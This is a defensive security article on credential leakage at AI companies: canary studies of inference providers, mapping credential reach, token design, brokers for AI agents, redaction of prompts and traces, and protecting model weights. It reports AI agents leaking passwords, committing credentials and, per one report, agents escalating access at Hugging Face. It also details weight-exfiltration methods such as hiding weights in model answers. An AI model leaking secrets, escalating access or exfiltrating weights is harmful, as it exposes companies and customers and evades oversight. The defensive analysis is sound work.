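A Chinese AI lab that Dragos doesn't name opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked as no data collection or Zero Data Retention. An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because a security program may visit links automatically. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese news digest, reports that the AI company MiniMax gave this explanation for links its systems visited. MiniMax said it has since turned the mechanism off on the affected routes and deleted the stored links.

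An automatic security check can't explain everything that happened at the unnamed lab, though. Somebody posted one of the links in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and people opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

In response to the findings, OpenRouter, a large router, removed three providers and withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models), some of them as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). OpenRouter also says the tests showed no breach of its own systems. Neither company has named its three providers or said whether they are the same ones, so outsiders can't check the claims or avoid those providers.

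The study reports three breached providers but not the total tested, so it can't give a rate of theft. It can also miss thieves, because a rival who wants to read prompts, or distil a model from its answers, has no reason to try an AWS key and, if careful, won't open the links. Three is therefore better read as a minimum for the services Dragos tested.

A customer can put canaries in its own prompts, as Dragos recommends, but can't use them to recover real secrets. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, advises replacing any credential that somebody may have pasted into a prompt. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells a tool to block such pastes, but the advice is sound without the tool because the customer controls only which company receives a prompt first, and any company that handles it later may keep a copy.

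## Narrowing what each credential can open

A company can limit in advance what a copied credential opens, even though it can't recall the copies. To do that, it first has to work out what each credential can access.

### Mapping reach

The team first lists its identities, meaning the people, service accounts and automated jobs that hold credentials. It then checks each service's settings and records which stores each identity can read or write. Next, it runs a secret scanner over those stores and records the credentials inside. Starting from any one credential, the team can then trace the stores it opens, the credentials in those stores, and so on until nothing new appears.

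The result for a small invented company might look like this:

| Credential | Stores it can read | Credentials left there |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling key | Training datasets | Dashboard token |
| Dashboard token | Evaluation results | Build key |
| Build key | Build logs | Serving key |
| Serving key | Model weights, customer prompts | None |

Suppose an intruder gets the dashboard token, a read-only token for displaying test scores. The token opens the evaluation results, where an engineer once pasted the build key into a note. The build key opens the build logs, where a failed job printed the serving key, and the serving key opens the model weights. The intruder has reached the weights in three steps without changing any files. Another round of searching opens no more stores, so the token has a scope of one store and a reach of four. The labelling key, which the company might give to outside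 contractors, has a reach of all five.

The map also helps the team decide what to fix first. If the team replaces the serving key and stops jobs from printing the new one, the other three credentials no longer lead to the weights. Replacing the build key and deleting the note would cut off only two, because anyone who already had a working build key could still read the logs. Working backwards from the weights therefore makes sense, since the links closest to them tend to lie on the most paths.

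Write permission creates links that this table would not show. If the dashboard token could change the code that a training job runs, an intruder could make the job send out its credentials, even if nobody had stored them in the repository. The attacker did this to LiteLLM in October. The map should record which programs run from each store and what those programs can open. Permission to create new keys or to act as another account also creates links.

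If the scanner misses a password, the map omits the access that password gives, so a credential may open more than the map shows. The map also goes out of date whenever a job writes a new log, so the team should rerun the scan on a schedule.

### The tokens Lasso found in 2023

In November 2023 the security firm Lasso searched Hugging Face and GitHub, found 1,681 valid Hugging Face tokens and mapped what they could open. Lanyado (2023) explains in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* that the team queried Hugging Face for each token's owner, the owner's organisations and the token's permissions, then listed the models and datasets that each owner could access. Lanyado does not describe a search for further credentials inside those models and datasets, so the figures cover only what the tokens opened directly, and their full reach may have been larger.

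The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, and 77 of them could write to organisations' repositories. To demonstrate this, the team created a model repository called "test" in the organisation that publishes Meta's Llama models. The team could also have altered 14 datasets that people downloaded tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month, or copied more than 10,000 private models.

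Lasso could not tell how many of those users needed write access. But a write token covered every repository its owner could change, so a person who wanted to upload one small model had far more access than the task required. The finding looks sound, since many of the organisations revoked their tokens on the day Lasso told them, although Lasso sells protection for AI systems and describes its results in dramatic terms.

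The study also explains why Hugging Face's retired organisation tokens, which belonged to a whole organisation instead of one person, could still read files. Hugging Face had blocked reading only in its Python library, so the team used a slightly altered copy of the library to download a private Microsoft model. A thief can alter any software on their own computer, so a service has to block retired tokens on its own servers. Hugging Face did so after Lasso reported the problem.

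Hugging Face went further in May 2024, after it detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored with Spaces, its application-hosting service. Its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) announced that the company had removed organisation tokens and made fine-grained tokens the default. The company also planned to drop the broad read and write tokens "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything the old ones did. More than two years later, it still offers read and write tokens.

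An organisation can restrict tokens before the old ones disappear. According to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, administrators on its Team and Enterprise plans can reject broad tokens or require approval for each fine-grained one. They can also list members' tokens, including unused and overly broad ones, which is a good start on mapping what each credential can open. But the default policy accepts every kind of token, so these restrictions don't apply until an administrator changes it.

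In July 2026 Hugging Face added ready-made sets of permissions for fine-grained tokens, so people no longer have to choose each permission themselves. One of the sets in Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) is "Full Access", so a rule that requires fine-grained tokens doesn't guarantee narrow ones. Anyone who finds a leaked token can now submit it to Hugging Face, which revokes it at once and emails the owner. When Lasso found leaked tokens, it had to contact the owners and wait for them to act.

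### Dividing up access

Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each application, so that the owner can revoke one without breaking the others. Separate tokens also make misuse easier to trace. According to GitHub's *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025), administrators can now search the audit logs for everything that one token did. The drawback is that owners have more tokens to keep track of and can forget some, as happened with Zeabur's administrator tokens. Splitting one broad token into five equally broad ones would make things worse, because a leak of any of them would expose everything.

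Separating read from write permission prevents some tampering, but a read-only credential, like the key Cursor gave Fireworks, is enough to copy data. For weights, a write-only credential may be more useful. A training job has to save checkpoints, but it only has to read old ones if it restarts after a failure. If its everyday key can't read them, a thief with that key can't copy them. The job then needs a second credential for restarts, and the storage has to keep earlier versions in case somebody overwrites a checkpoint. Some services don't offer write-only credentials. On Hugging Face, for example, a write token can also read.

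Training and serving should use separate accounts. The training account needs the datasets and checkpoints, while the serving account needs only the released model. If one account does both jobs, an intruder who gets in through the customer-facing service can also reach unreleased models. Once the accounts are separate, a person or program must move each finished model from training to serving. The credential used for this can access both sides, so it deserves the closest protection.

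In June 2026, Hugging Face introduced service accounts for automated work of this sort. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) describes them as identities that belong to an Enterprise organisation instead of an employee and can use only fine-grained tokens. They keep working when staff leave, which is convenient but removes an occasion when somebody might have revoked an unneeded token. Each account should therefore have a named person who reviews it.

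Network restrictions make a stolen credential useless from most places. Hugging Face's *Network Security* describes a setting, available only on the Enterprise Plus plan, that blocks access to an organisation's resources from outside a list of addresses, even with a valid token. Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* describes a similar check on requests to Claude, also only for Enterprise customers. Small companies may therefore have to pay for much else to get this protection from these providers.

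The restriction also inconveniences legitimate users. HackerOne's *IP Allowlists* warns that people whose addresses change may occasionally lose access, and staff who travel will need to connect through the company's network first. Allowing a cloud provider's whole address range to avoid these problems would also let in a thief who rents a machine there. Even a short list fails if the intruder can join the company's network, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

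Some actions are rare enough for a person to approve each one. Exporting a complete dataset or set of weights is a good candidate, because training jobs can still read the same files inside the company without approval. Approving an export has to require something a credential thief won't have, such as a separate device. LiteLLM's relaxed release rule accepted approval from any two engineers, and the attacker had tokens from two of them.

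Approval takes time, and a person who receives forty requests a day will stop reading them, so the threshold should be high enough that requests are unusual. Hugging Face's approval setting covers new tokens, not exports, and members must wait for an administrator to respond. Hugging Face automatically approves administrators' own fine-grained tokens, so the setting wouldn't stop a thief who had taken over an administrator's account.

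### Credentials that expire

Hugging Face has offered workload identity since June 2026 for automated jobs that publish models, and Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* sets out the exchange:

1. The service that runs the job, such as GitHub Actions, issues a signed statement of which repository, branch and workflow file (the job's instructions) the job comes from.
2. The job sends this statement to Hugging Face and names the model repository it wants to change.
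3. Hugging Face checks the signature and compares the details with those that the model's owner has entered. If they match exactly, it returns a token that works for 60 minutes and only on that repository.

The owner should specify the branch and workflow file as well as the repository. Otherwise, an intruder who can add a job anywhere in the repository may be able to get a token. An intruder who can change the approved workflow can still get one, and PyPI's *Security model* warns that weaknesses in a workflow can be equivalent to a compromised credential.

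Jobs that run for more than an hour have to repeat the exchange, and on services other than GitHub the team has to set up part of it by hand. Hugging Face's version issues a read-only token for gated models, whose publishers control who may download them, but that token can't read private repositories. The token for a single repository can read a private one, but it also permits changes. A job that only needs to read one private model must therefore run with write permission or go back to a stored token.

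Many services don't accept workload identity. For those services, a program can prove its identity to a vault, which stores secrets and releases them to approved callers. According to *AI Identity* (2026), HashiCorp's Vault now accepts such proof directly, which solves the old problem of needing a stored key to fetch other keys. But the key the program fetches may still be long-lasting, and the program can leak it like any other key.

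The benefit of a short lifetime is easy to calculate. On average, the number of leaked keys that work at any moment is

N = λT,

where λ is the number of leaks a year and T is how long each leaked key stays valid, in years. With ten leaks a year and keys that stay valid for a year, there are ten live keys at any moment. If each key lasts an hour, T is 1/8,760 and N is about 0.001. Put another way, strangers could use one of the leaked keys for at most ten hours in the whole year. The agent traces that Fireworks exposed came mostly from 2025, so hour-long credentials in them would have been useless to the attacker.

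This calculation assumes that shorter lifetimes don't change the number of leaks, but they can. A program with one long-lived key may leak it once, while a job that runs every hour and prints a new token to a public log each time leaks 8,760 tokens a year. N is then 1 even if each token lasts only an hour, so the team still has to stop the job from printing tokens.

An hour is also plenty of time for an automated attack. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs an attack on a company's AI system in which credentials left its servers 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived. Even a PyPI token, which lasts only 15 minutes, would have given the thief more than 13 minutes to use it if it was new. Expiry protects best against people who find a credential later, in an old commit or a stored dataset. When someone takes a credential immediately, the company depends on its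 scope to limit the damage.

### Brokers for AI agents

An AI agent that can read a key can also leak it, by accident or because of a prompt injection, which is a hostile instruction hidden in something the agent reads. Telling the agent to keep the key secret doesn't reliably prevent either. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that agent software still has no standard way of handling secrets.

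A broker is a separate program that holds the agent's key and uses it on the agent's behalf. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, places one beside each agent. The agent sends the broker a request without a key. The broker checks the request's destination and size and how many requests the agent has sent, then adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. The design responds to an audit that found keys scattered through start-up scripts, configuration files and project folders.

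An intruder who takes over the agent can still send requests through the broker, and may be able to copy data that way. But they can't take the key and use it elsewhere, so shutting down the agent ends their access. The key also stays out of the agent's traces. If Cursor's agents had worked this way, their traces would have contained fewer credentials for the attacker to find.

A broker can also apply narrower limits than the service behind it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker that gives the agent permission for particular actions, with a fixed form for each web request. If a storage provider's narrowest key opens a whole bucket, such a broker could still restrict the agent to one folder. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it against prompt injection and misuse.

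Researchers tested the basic idea in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), using a product called Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code completed an authenticated request without ever holding a reusable credential, and unrelated addresses received no credential. The researchers used their own account and sent only read-only requests to outside services, so the test shows that the separation worked in one configuration. They list least privilege, approval of actions and correct configuration among the problems that remain. Hiding the key won't protect the models if the broker's rules let the agent download all of them.

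*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes adding keys that never leave a hardware device, task limits that a person signs in advance, and human approval for individual actions. An agent could then prepare a large export, but a person would have to approve it. These approvals would slow down agents whose main attraction is that they work unattended.

Running a broker takes effort because the team has to connect it to every service the agent uses, write rules for each service, and handle refusals when an agent has an unusual but legitimate task. A broker also protects only the keys the team has moved into it, so the team should scan the agent's working folders for other keys when installing it.

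### Fresh credentials and the services that issue them

An intruder who controls a machine can often request new credentials the same way the machine's own programs do. According to noze, OpenAI's agents did this at Hugging Face, using a machine's identity to obtain fresh tokens. Token expiry does little to stop this, because the intruder can keep replacing tokens until somebody removes the intruder or withdraws the machine's permissions. Tying tokens to a private key doesn't solve the problem either, because the intruder may be able to use the key without copying it off the machine.

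A company can still let fewer programs make these requests. After the intrusion, Hugging Face blocked the programs in its clusters from reaching the service that supplies the machines' cloud credentials. Blocking access would break any program that relied on the service, so a team first has to find those programs and give them another source of credentials.

The service that issues credentials is a more valuable target than any single machine. The agents also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, which let them make valid tokens themselves. Each token was short-lived, but the agents could make as many as they liked. Defenders can stop this by replacing the signing key, but that also interrupts every legitimate program until it gets a new token. It is better to keep the signing key where ordinary programs can't read it, preferably in a hardware device that signs tokens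 without revealing the key.

Brokers and other shared connections concentrate risk in the same way. At Hugging Face, noze reports, the agents stole the credential for a connector that several clusters shared. A set-up mistake had given the connector's account full administrator rights, so that one credential controlled all of those clusters. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) points out that the agents gained these higher levels of access without defeating any authentication control. Delinea sells privileged-access management software, but its reading agrees with noze's on this point.

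Some services can issue credentials for a whole workforce. Hugging Face's *Token Exchange for Organizations (RFC 8693)* describes a feature that lets a company's own software issue tokens for its members without asking each of them. On a reach map, the row for that software should include everything those tokens could open, even if no tokens are stored there. The company can shrink the row by running separate issuers for training and serving, each unable to issue credentials for the other's stores. It then has two issuers to secure.

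## Protecting datasets, stored prompts and agent traces

Narrow credentials limit which stores an intruder can open, but the intruder can go further if one of those stores contains another working credential. Stored prompts and agent traces often contain them, because people paste keys into prompts and agents print them while debugging. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected all of the computer's variables and leaked live passwords. The assistant read entire configuration files in ten sessions, and a company that stored those sessions could have kept ten more copies of the passwords.

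Companies also copy this data often. An engineer saves prompts to reproduce a bug, a research team reuses them for training, and outside firms receive them for labelling or evaluation. Each copy tends to have looser access rules than the original because the people who made it think of it as test data. Some outside firms also hold their customers' keys. TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach* reports that Braintrust, which helps companies monitor AI models, asked every customer to replace the keys they had stored with it after a security incident. At that point, it knew of only one affected customer.

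### The Together AI leak

Together AI, which runs open models for paying customers, published *Security event* (2026) on 21 November 2026. The notice is about stolen prompts that customers had sent to its serverless inference service in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details.

Together AI had saved samples of requests to three models, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, in a private repository on Hugging Face. Most were from 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July. The company says it was authorised to collect them for software testing.

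An AI coding agent then committed a credential for that private repository to xorl, one of the company's public GitHub repositories. An automated scanner detected the credential and Together AI reverted the commit, but by then an intruder had used the credential to download the samples. The intruder searched them for credentials to other services and tested the ones they found, including five canaries from Dragos's study.

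Reverting a commit leaves the key in the repository's history. Together AI presumably also revoked the key, but Faisal mentions only the revert and gives no date for the commit or the download.

Dragos began sending canaries in July, so those five came from the July samples and the download can't have happened before then. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the earliest of the three breaches Dragos found dates from mid-July, which would fit a theft soon after the last main sampling date. Dragos hasn't named the providers, but if Together AI was the one breached in mid-July, about four months passed between the theft and the notice.

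None of the three had noticed its breach. Together AI's scanner had detected the exposed key, so if Together AI was one of the three, it found the leak but missed the download. It might have discovered the download by checking the private repository's access records as soon as the scanner flagged the key.

The attack could have failed at two earlier points. GitHub's push protection might have blocked the upload of the key, which Together AI's scanner seems to have caught only after publication. Together AI could also have removed credentials from the samples before saving them. Dragos's canaries included AWS keys, which are among the easiest secrets to recognise. If the five canaries were AWS keys, the samples had probably never been through a redactor (a program that finds and removes secrets in text).

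When Together AI published its notice, it was still reviewing whether the intruder had found any real credentials, and whether the samples contained sensitive personal information or other customer data. It said it had no reason to believe the intruder had shared the samples, and it understood that they had since been deleted. But nobody can check that an intruder has deleted every copy, so customers who sent credentials to those three models in June or July should replace them without waiting for the review.

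Together AI has since moved to narrower or short-lived credentials, and to access without stored keys where services support it. It checks every proposed code change for credentials and has changed its rules for coding agents. New accounts now have zero data retention by default, but existing customers who send sensitive prompts have to switch it on themselves.

### Live keys in a public web archive

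Training data collected from the web contains credentials too. Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages that many developers use to train language models. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how Truffle Security, which makes the TruffleHog scanner, searched the December 2024 archive. It held 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages, stored in 90,000 files. Twenty servers downloaded the files, split them into records and ran the scanner on each one. The team counted only the secrets that still worked when tested.

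It found 11,908 working secrets of 219 types. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. The average is more than 200 pages per secret because web developers reuse keys. Of the secrets, 63% were on more than one page, and one key for the neighbourhood-rating service WalkScore appeared 57,029 times. The most common type was a key for Mailchimp, an email marketing service. Developers had written nearly 1,500 of these into the code of web pages, where any visitor could read them.

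Despite the title of Leon's article, Truffle scanned the Common Crawl archive, not DeepSeek's training set, which outsiders can't examine. Developers usually remove duplicates and low-quality pages from Common Crawl before training, so outsiders don't know how many of the secrets reached a particular model. A model trained on a key may not be able to reproduce it, though it is more likely to if the key appeared thousands of times in its training data. A thief would find it much easier to download the archive and scan it, as Truffle did, than to extract the keys from a model.

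Leon is more worried that models learn from these pages to write keys directly into code. Expired and invented keys, which far outnumber live ones in the archive, would teach that habit just as well. This seems plausible, but Truffle didn't train or test a model, and Leon acknowledges that later training and the user's prompt also affect what a model writes.

The study shows that deleting a leaked key from a web page isn't enough, because the archive keeps the old version. Truffle contacted the companies whose users had leaked the most keys instead of trying to reach some 12,000 website owners, and those companies revoked or replaced several thousand keys.

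A developer with its own collection of private code and agent traces should expect more secrets per page than Truffle found, since GitGuardian finds them far more often in private repositories than in public ones. The developer needs to remove them before training, because deleting them from the dataset afterwards doesn't change the trained model.

### Redacting before or after storage

A redactor that runs before storage keeps any secret it catches off the disk. For agents it can also be very accurate, because the company knows which credentials it gave the agent and can search for those exact values, including passwords that look like ordinary words. That search will miss credentials the agent has encoded or printed in pieces, and any key the agent found on its own. The redactor's mistakes are also permanent. File hashes look a lot like keys, and if the redactor deletes one that an engineer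 needs, nobody can get it back.

Redacting after storage, like scanning code after a commit, allows slower methods and repeat scans for new key formats. But an intruder already reading the store can see the original text before it is redacted, and copies may remain in backups or with a vendor afterward. It is probably best to remove exact matches for known secrets and known key formats before storage, then scan the stored data every night for the rest.

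Redaction interferes less with debugging if the redactor replaces each secret with a consistent label, such as "storage key 1". An engineer can then see that two requests used different keys, which may have caused the bug. The labels also do little harm to training data, since the real values serve no legitimate purpose in training.

Redactors also fail when they don't cover every file. For example, a program may save failed requests, including the header that contains the key, in a separate folder for debugging.

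Even a very good redactor leaves a lot behind in a large store. Suppose a company has 10 million traces, with one credential per hundred traces on average. The number of working credentials left after redaction is

L = N(1 − r)w,

where N is the number of credentials at the start, r is the share the redactor catches and w is the share that still work. Here N is 100,000. A redactor that catches 99% leaves 1,000, and if a fifth of those still work, L is 200. Cursor's attacker got into its workplace tools with credentials from a small number of traces, so 200 is far too many. To bring L below one, the redactor would have to catch more than 99.995%.

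Few redactors catch 99% of credentials. Together, the two scanners that Apiiro tried on Claude Code's settings files flagged only 81% of the affected files. If they did equally well on individual credentials in traces, they would miss 19,000 out of 100,000.

A credential that appears in several traces is more likely to survive redaction. If each one appears in eight traces, the 100,000 are copies of 12,500 different credentials. A redactor that misses 1% of copies at random will leave at least one copy of about 8% of them (1 − 0.99⁸), or nearly 1,000 credentials. The company can easily remove most of the remaining copies by searching the whole store for every credential the redactor has found at least once. That doesn't work for a kind of password the redactor never detects, because it will miss all eight copies.

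Whenever the redactor finds a working credential, the company should also revoke it or tell the customer who owns it. Revoking the credential lowers w in the formula, because any copies that the redactor missed stop working.

### Collecting less and deleting sooner

A company can also avoid storing the text at all. Some AI tools collect far more than they need, and Grok Build is an extreme case. Live in the Future reports that in a July 2026 test on a 12-gigabyte repository, the agent uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, over 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the model needed. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex uploaded no such repository bundle, so a coding agent can evidently work without one.

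According to Penligent's *Grok Build CLI Repository Uploads, What the Wire Capture Proved*, the upload included the repository's commit history, with any deleted keys still in it, and a file that the researcher had told the agent not to read. Penligent also says the recording doesn't prove that xAI trained on the code. The upload was a risk either way, because anyone who got into the storage where it was kept could have searched it.

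A company might collect less in its traces by recording that the agent opened a file and how long the file was, but not its contents, much as Notion's transcripts left out the results of tool calls. Engineers then can't replay a session exactly. The missing contents matter more for training, because a model learning from an agent's work needs to see what the agent saw. So a company that trains on traces will probably keep the contents of some and rely on redaction for those.

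Sampling is a reasonable compromise. If the company in the earlier example kept 1% of its traces, they would contain 1,000 credentials, and a redactor that catches 99% of them would leave ten. Sampling fails if people keep making new samples and forget the old ones, or turn on detailed logging during an outage and never turn it off. Together AI's samples came mostly from four days, but an intruder still found five credentials to try.

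The same principle applies to data sent to vendors. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used its API website. Mixpanel held only limited analytics data, so when intruders got into its systems, no chats, requests, passwords or API keys were exposed, according to OpenAI.

Deleting data on a schedule leaves less for an intruder to find. A company that stores traces at a steady rate holds about 92% fewer if it keeps them for 30 days instead of a year. Most of the traces stolen from Cursor's shared bucket dated from 2025, so a 90-day limit would have removed them long before the attack. But it would also have removed training data that Cursor evidently wanted to keep.

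A company can delete stored prompts after a month. Engineers will lose old examples of rare bugs, but that loss is usually tolerable. Investigators also need old records, but mostly of who read which file and when. The company can keep those access records for years, provided they contain no secrets.

Scheduled deletion often misses copies. Backups may last longer than the original, and a vendor with a copy may have its own deletion schedule or none. Samples deleted from a Hugging Face repository remain in its Git history, so the team has to rewrite that history or delete the whole repository.

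### What zero retention leaves out

If a provider keeps its promise of zero data retention, an intruder who breaks in next month won't find today's requests. As Dragos's study indicated, zero retention doesn't protect against an intruder who is already copying requests as they arrive.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that the promise also binds only the company that makes it. Every company that handles a routed request can see the whole prompt. Novita, another host of open models, confirmed that it had forwarded some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax. OpenRouter is now checking network paths to find providers that forward requests this way.

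Security logs can also keep data from requests marked for zero retention, as MiniMax's did when its automatic link checks recorded links from such requests. MiniMax says it recorded only the links and network addresses. But a link can itself be a credential, and Microsoft's researchers exposed 38 terabytes of data through one such link in 2023. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to some of those models as exposed.

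Customers can also choose the wrong setting. On OpenRouter, turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that store them. A customer who wants zero retention has to ask for it separately, and should check that the setting changes which providers receive the requests.

Zero retention leaves a provider nothing to train on and makes it harder to reproduce faults or investigate abuse. After a breach, the provider may also be unable to tell customers which of their prompts an intruder saw. Customers who choose zero retention should keep their own record of when they sent sensitive material and to whom.

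Sending sensitive prompts directly to the company that runs the model avoids routers and resellers. Running an open model on a team's own machine avoids the outside provider too, but the team then has to secure the machine and its logs itself. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos suggests for this costs $6,950. Dragos thinks that for most teams, running their own model makes sense only for the most sensitive work.

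### Separate encryption keys and vendor access

Cloud services commonly encrypt stored files by default, which protects the data if someone steals the disks. But the service decrypts a file for any caller with permission to read it, so a thief with the storage credentials gets the readable text. Encryption helps against stolen credentials only if decryption requires a second permission that those credentials don't include.

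If each customer or month has a separate encryption key, a thief who gets one key can read only part of the store. The company can also destroy a key to make every copy of that part unreadable, including the backups, which solves much of the deletion problem. Separate keys don't hinder an engineer who needs one customer's trace, but a search or training run over the whole store needs all of them. This makes the training job the best target for an intruder.

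Using separate keys for storage and decryption doesn't help if people keep them together. If Cursor had encrypted its traces and Fireworks still needed to read them, Fireworks would have held both the storage key and permission to decrypt. Whoever took the storage key could quite possibly have taken the decryption permission too.

A company can run a vendor's queries against the data on its own systems and return the results instead of handing over the files. An evaluation firm, for example, might need only the percentage of sessions in which the agent failed, or fifty examples of one error. The company can record each query, redact the results and cut off access at any time, none of which it can do once the vendor has a copy. But the company has to build and run the system, and the vendor can't explore the data freely. This approach also won't work if the vendor has to train a model on the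 data using its own machines.

Giving a vendor a query interface without a volume limit is little safer than giving it a copy of the traces. At 1,000 traces per request and one request a second, a thief with the vendor's key could download all 10 million traces in under three hours. A cap of 10,000 traces a day would extend that to 1,000 days. The thief could still get 10,000 traces on the first day. At the earlier rates, these would contain 100 credentials without redaction and about one with it.

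If a vendor needs the files, the company can make a redacted copy for that one project, with an agreed deletion date, and give the vendor a key that expires when the project ends. Each vendor's copy should also contain a different canary credential.

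## Keeping model weights from being copied out

Even a small part of a stolen dataset may contain a working credential, but stolen weights are usually worth little until the thief has most of the files. Slowing the copying can therefore give a defender time to stop the theft. RAND cautions that many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, and that perhaps a quarter of such a model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

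### Where the weights are and who reads them

The checkpoints, the registry and every serving machine hold the whole model, and backups may contain it too. Outside companies that host the model or run it on their own machines may also have copies. Training, evaluation, release, serving and backup jobs all read these files, as do some researchers.

Nearly everything that reads a model's weights is a program. RAND says most uses of weights don't need free access to the files, so a researcher can run a model, and even fine-tune it, without being able to read the files. For staff who need more access, it suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with restricted output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 copy them. Some of its experts thought weights couldn't be secure unless a company cut access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought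 this unnecessary or unworkable.

The serving machines' credential is the hardest to restrict, because each new machine has to read the whole model when it starts. To the storage system, a thief with that credential looks like another server. The company can accept the credential only from the serving network and compare the number of downloads with the number of machines it has started.

RAND also recommends that no outside service have access to weights that need protection from criminal groups. That would rule out keeping them on an outside hub or with a host like Fireworks, where an intruder reached some customers' incomplete models. Many small companies can't follow this advice, but they can delete old checkpoints from the outside service and keep unreleased models elsewhere.

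### How long copying takes

The time needed to copy a file is

t = 8S/B,

where S is its size in bytes and B is the speed of the connection in bits per second. A model with 70 billion parameters (its weights) at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). The slowest speed in the table, 400 kilobytes an hour, is an example RAND gives of a limit for researchers who run their own code on the weights.

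| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 13 days | 40 years |
| The model at four bits per weight | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 3 days | 10 years |
| The model at a sixteenth of its size | 8.75 GB | 70 seconds | 19 hours | 2.5 years |
| A fine-tuning adapter | 100 MB | Under a second | 13 minutes | 10 days |

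An adapter contains only the changes that customise a general model, so if that model is public, a thief needs to copy only the adapter. Copying the full model at 1 megabit a second takes almost two weeks, which gives a company time to notice, but the adapter will probably have been copied before anyone reads the alert. A company that customises open models therefore has to protect its adapters mainly through narrow permissions and approvals.

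A limit set as a share of the model's size has the same weakness. RAND suggests that some interfaces let out no more than 1% of the weights a year. For this model that is 1.4 GB, enough to copy out 14 adapters.

Models still work reasonably well at four bits per weight, so RAND advises setting transfer limits as if a thief needed to move only a tenth of the model's size in memory, or preferably less. One of its examples, a monthly quota of 1 GB for each of perhaps 50 approved researchers, is too generous by that standard. A single researcher's quota comes to 1.2% of a one-terabyte model per year, but a thief with all 50 credentials could take 50 GB a month, enough to copy a 250 GB four-bit version in five months. Individual quotas work well against one stolen credential, but the company also needs a cap on the total.

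### Compression and slow leakage

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests how far a thief could shrink a model before sending it out. Ordinary compression has to produce a model that runs efficiently. A thief's compressed copy doesn't have to, and the thief can repair any damage later with more training. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of its original size (the paper reports a 16-fold reduction), and then trained it on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

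A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% when it was compressed to about a fifth of its original size, and to 48.5% at about a tenth, though the team used far less training to repair it. The paper's highest compression figures, 100 times and more, are based on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals. The team did not fully test how well that model worked afterwards. Defenders should plan for compression of around 16 times and treat 100 times as possible but unproven.

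A patient thief could avoid large transfers altogether. An intruder who controls the machine that serves a model could hide pieces of the weights in its answers to accounts that the intruder has set up. Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days this would take as

T = Mc/(ENs),

where M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can hold hidden data. For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 accounts and a tenth of each answer, theft through text alone would take about 16 years, or six months if the thief first compressed the weights 32 times. If each account also received one image a day, the theft would take about four months without compression and four days with it.

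These figures favour the attacker. The team chose 200,000 as the most accounts a thief could use without attracting attention. With 2,000, stealing the compressed weights through text would take about 50 years. The team also assumes that the defender has only a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any day. At that rate, even the four-month theft succeeds 89% of the time, so compression hardly matters. At 1% a day, the four-month theft succeeds 31% of the time and the four-day theft 96%. Better monitoring therefore helps a great deal only if something else keeps the theft slow.

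Brown and colleagues also tried altering the weights to make theft harder. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. A hidden watermark was more useful. It recorded when and where the company had made a copy, so it could show which copy leaked, although it couldn't prevent the theft. The watermark took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, but the team did not test deliberate attempts to remove it.

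That might have helped Meta in 2023, when the weights of its Llama model appeared online. The leak started with approved researchers to whom Meta had sent the files, so it didn't require a stolen credential.

### Egress limits

A cap on outgoing data limits how much an intruder can steal, however they got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. The cap still works against an intruder with a valid stolen credential, provided it covers all outgoing traffic and the credential can't change it. An intruder can get around the cap if the credential lets them raise it on a settings page or start a backup that is exempt from it. To defend against state hackers, RAND recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, for example with cables that can carry only a little data.

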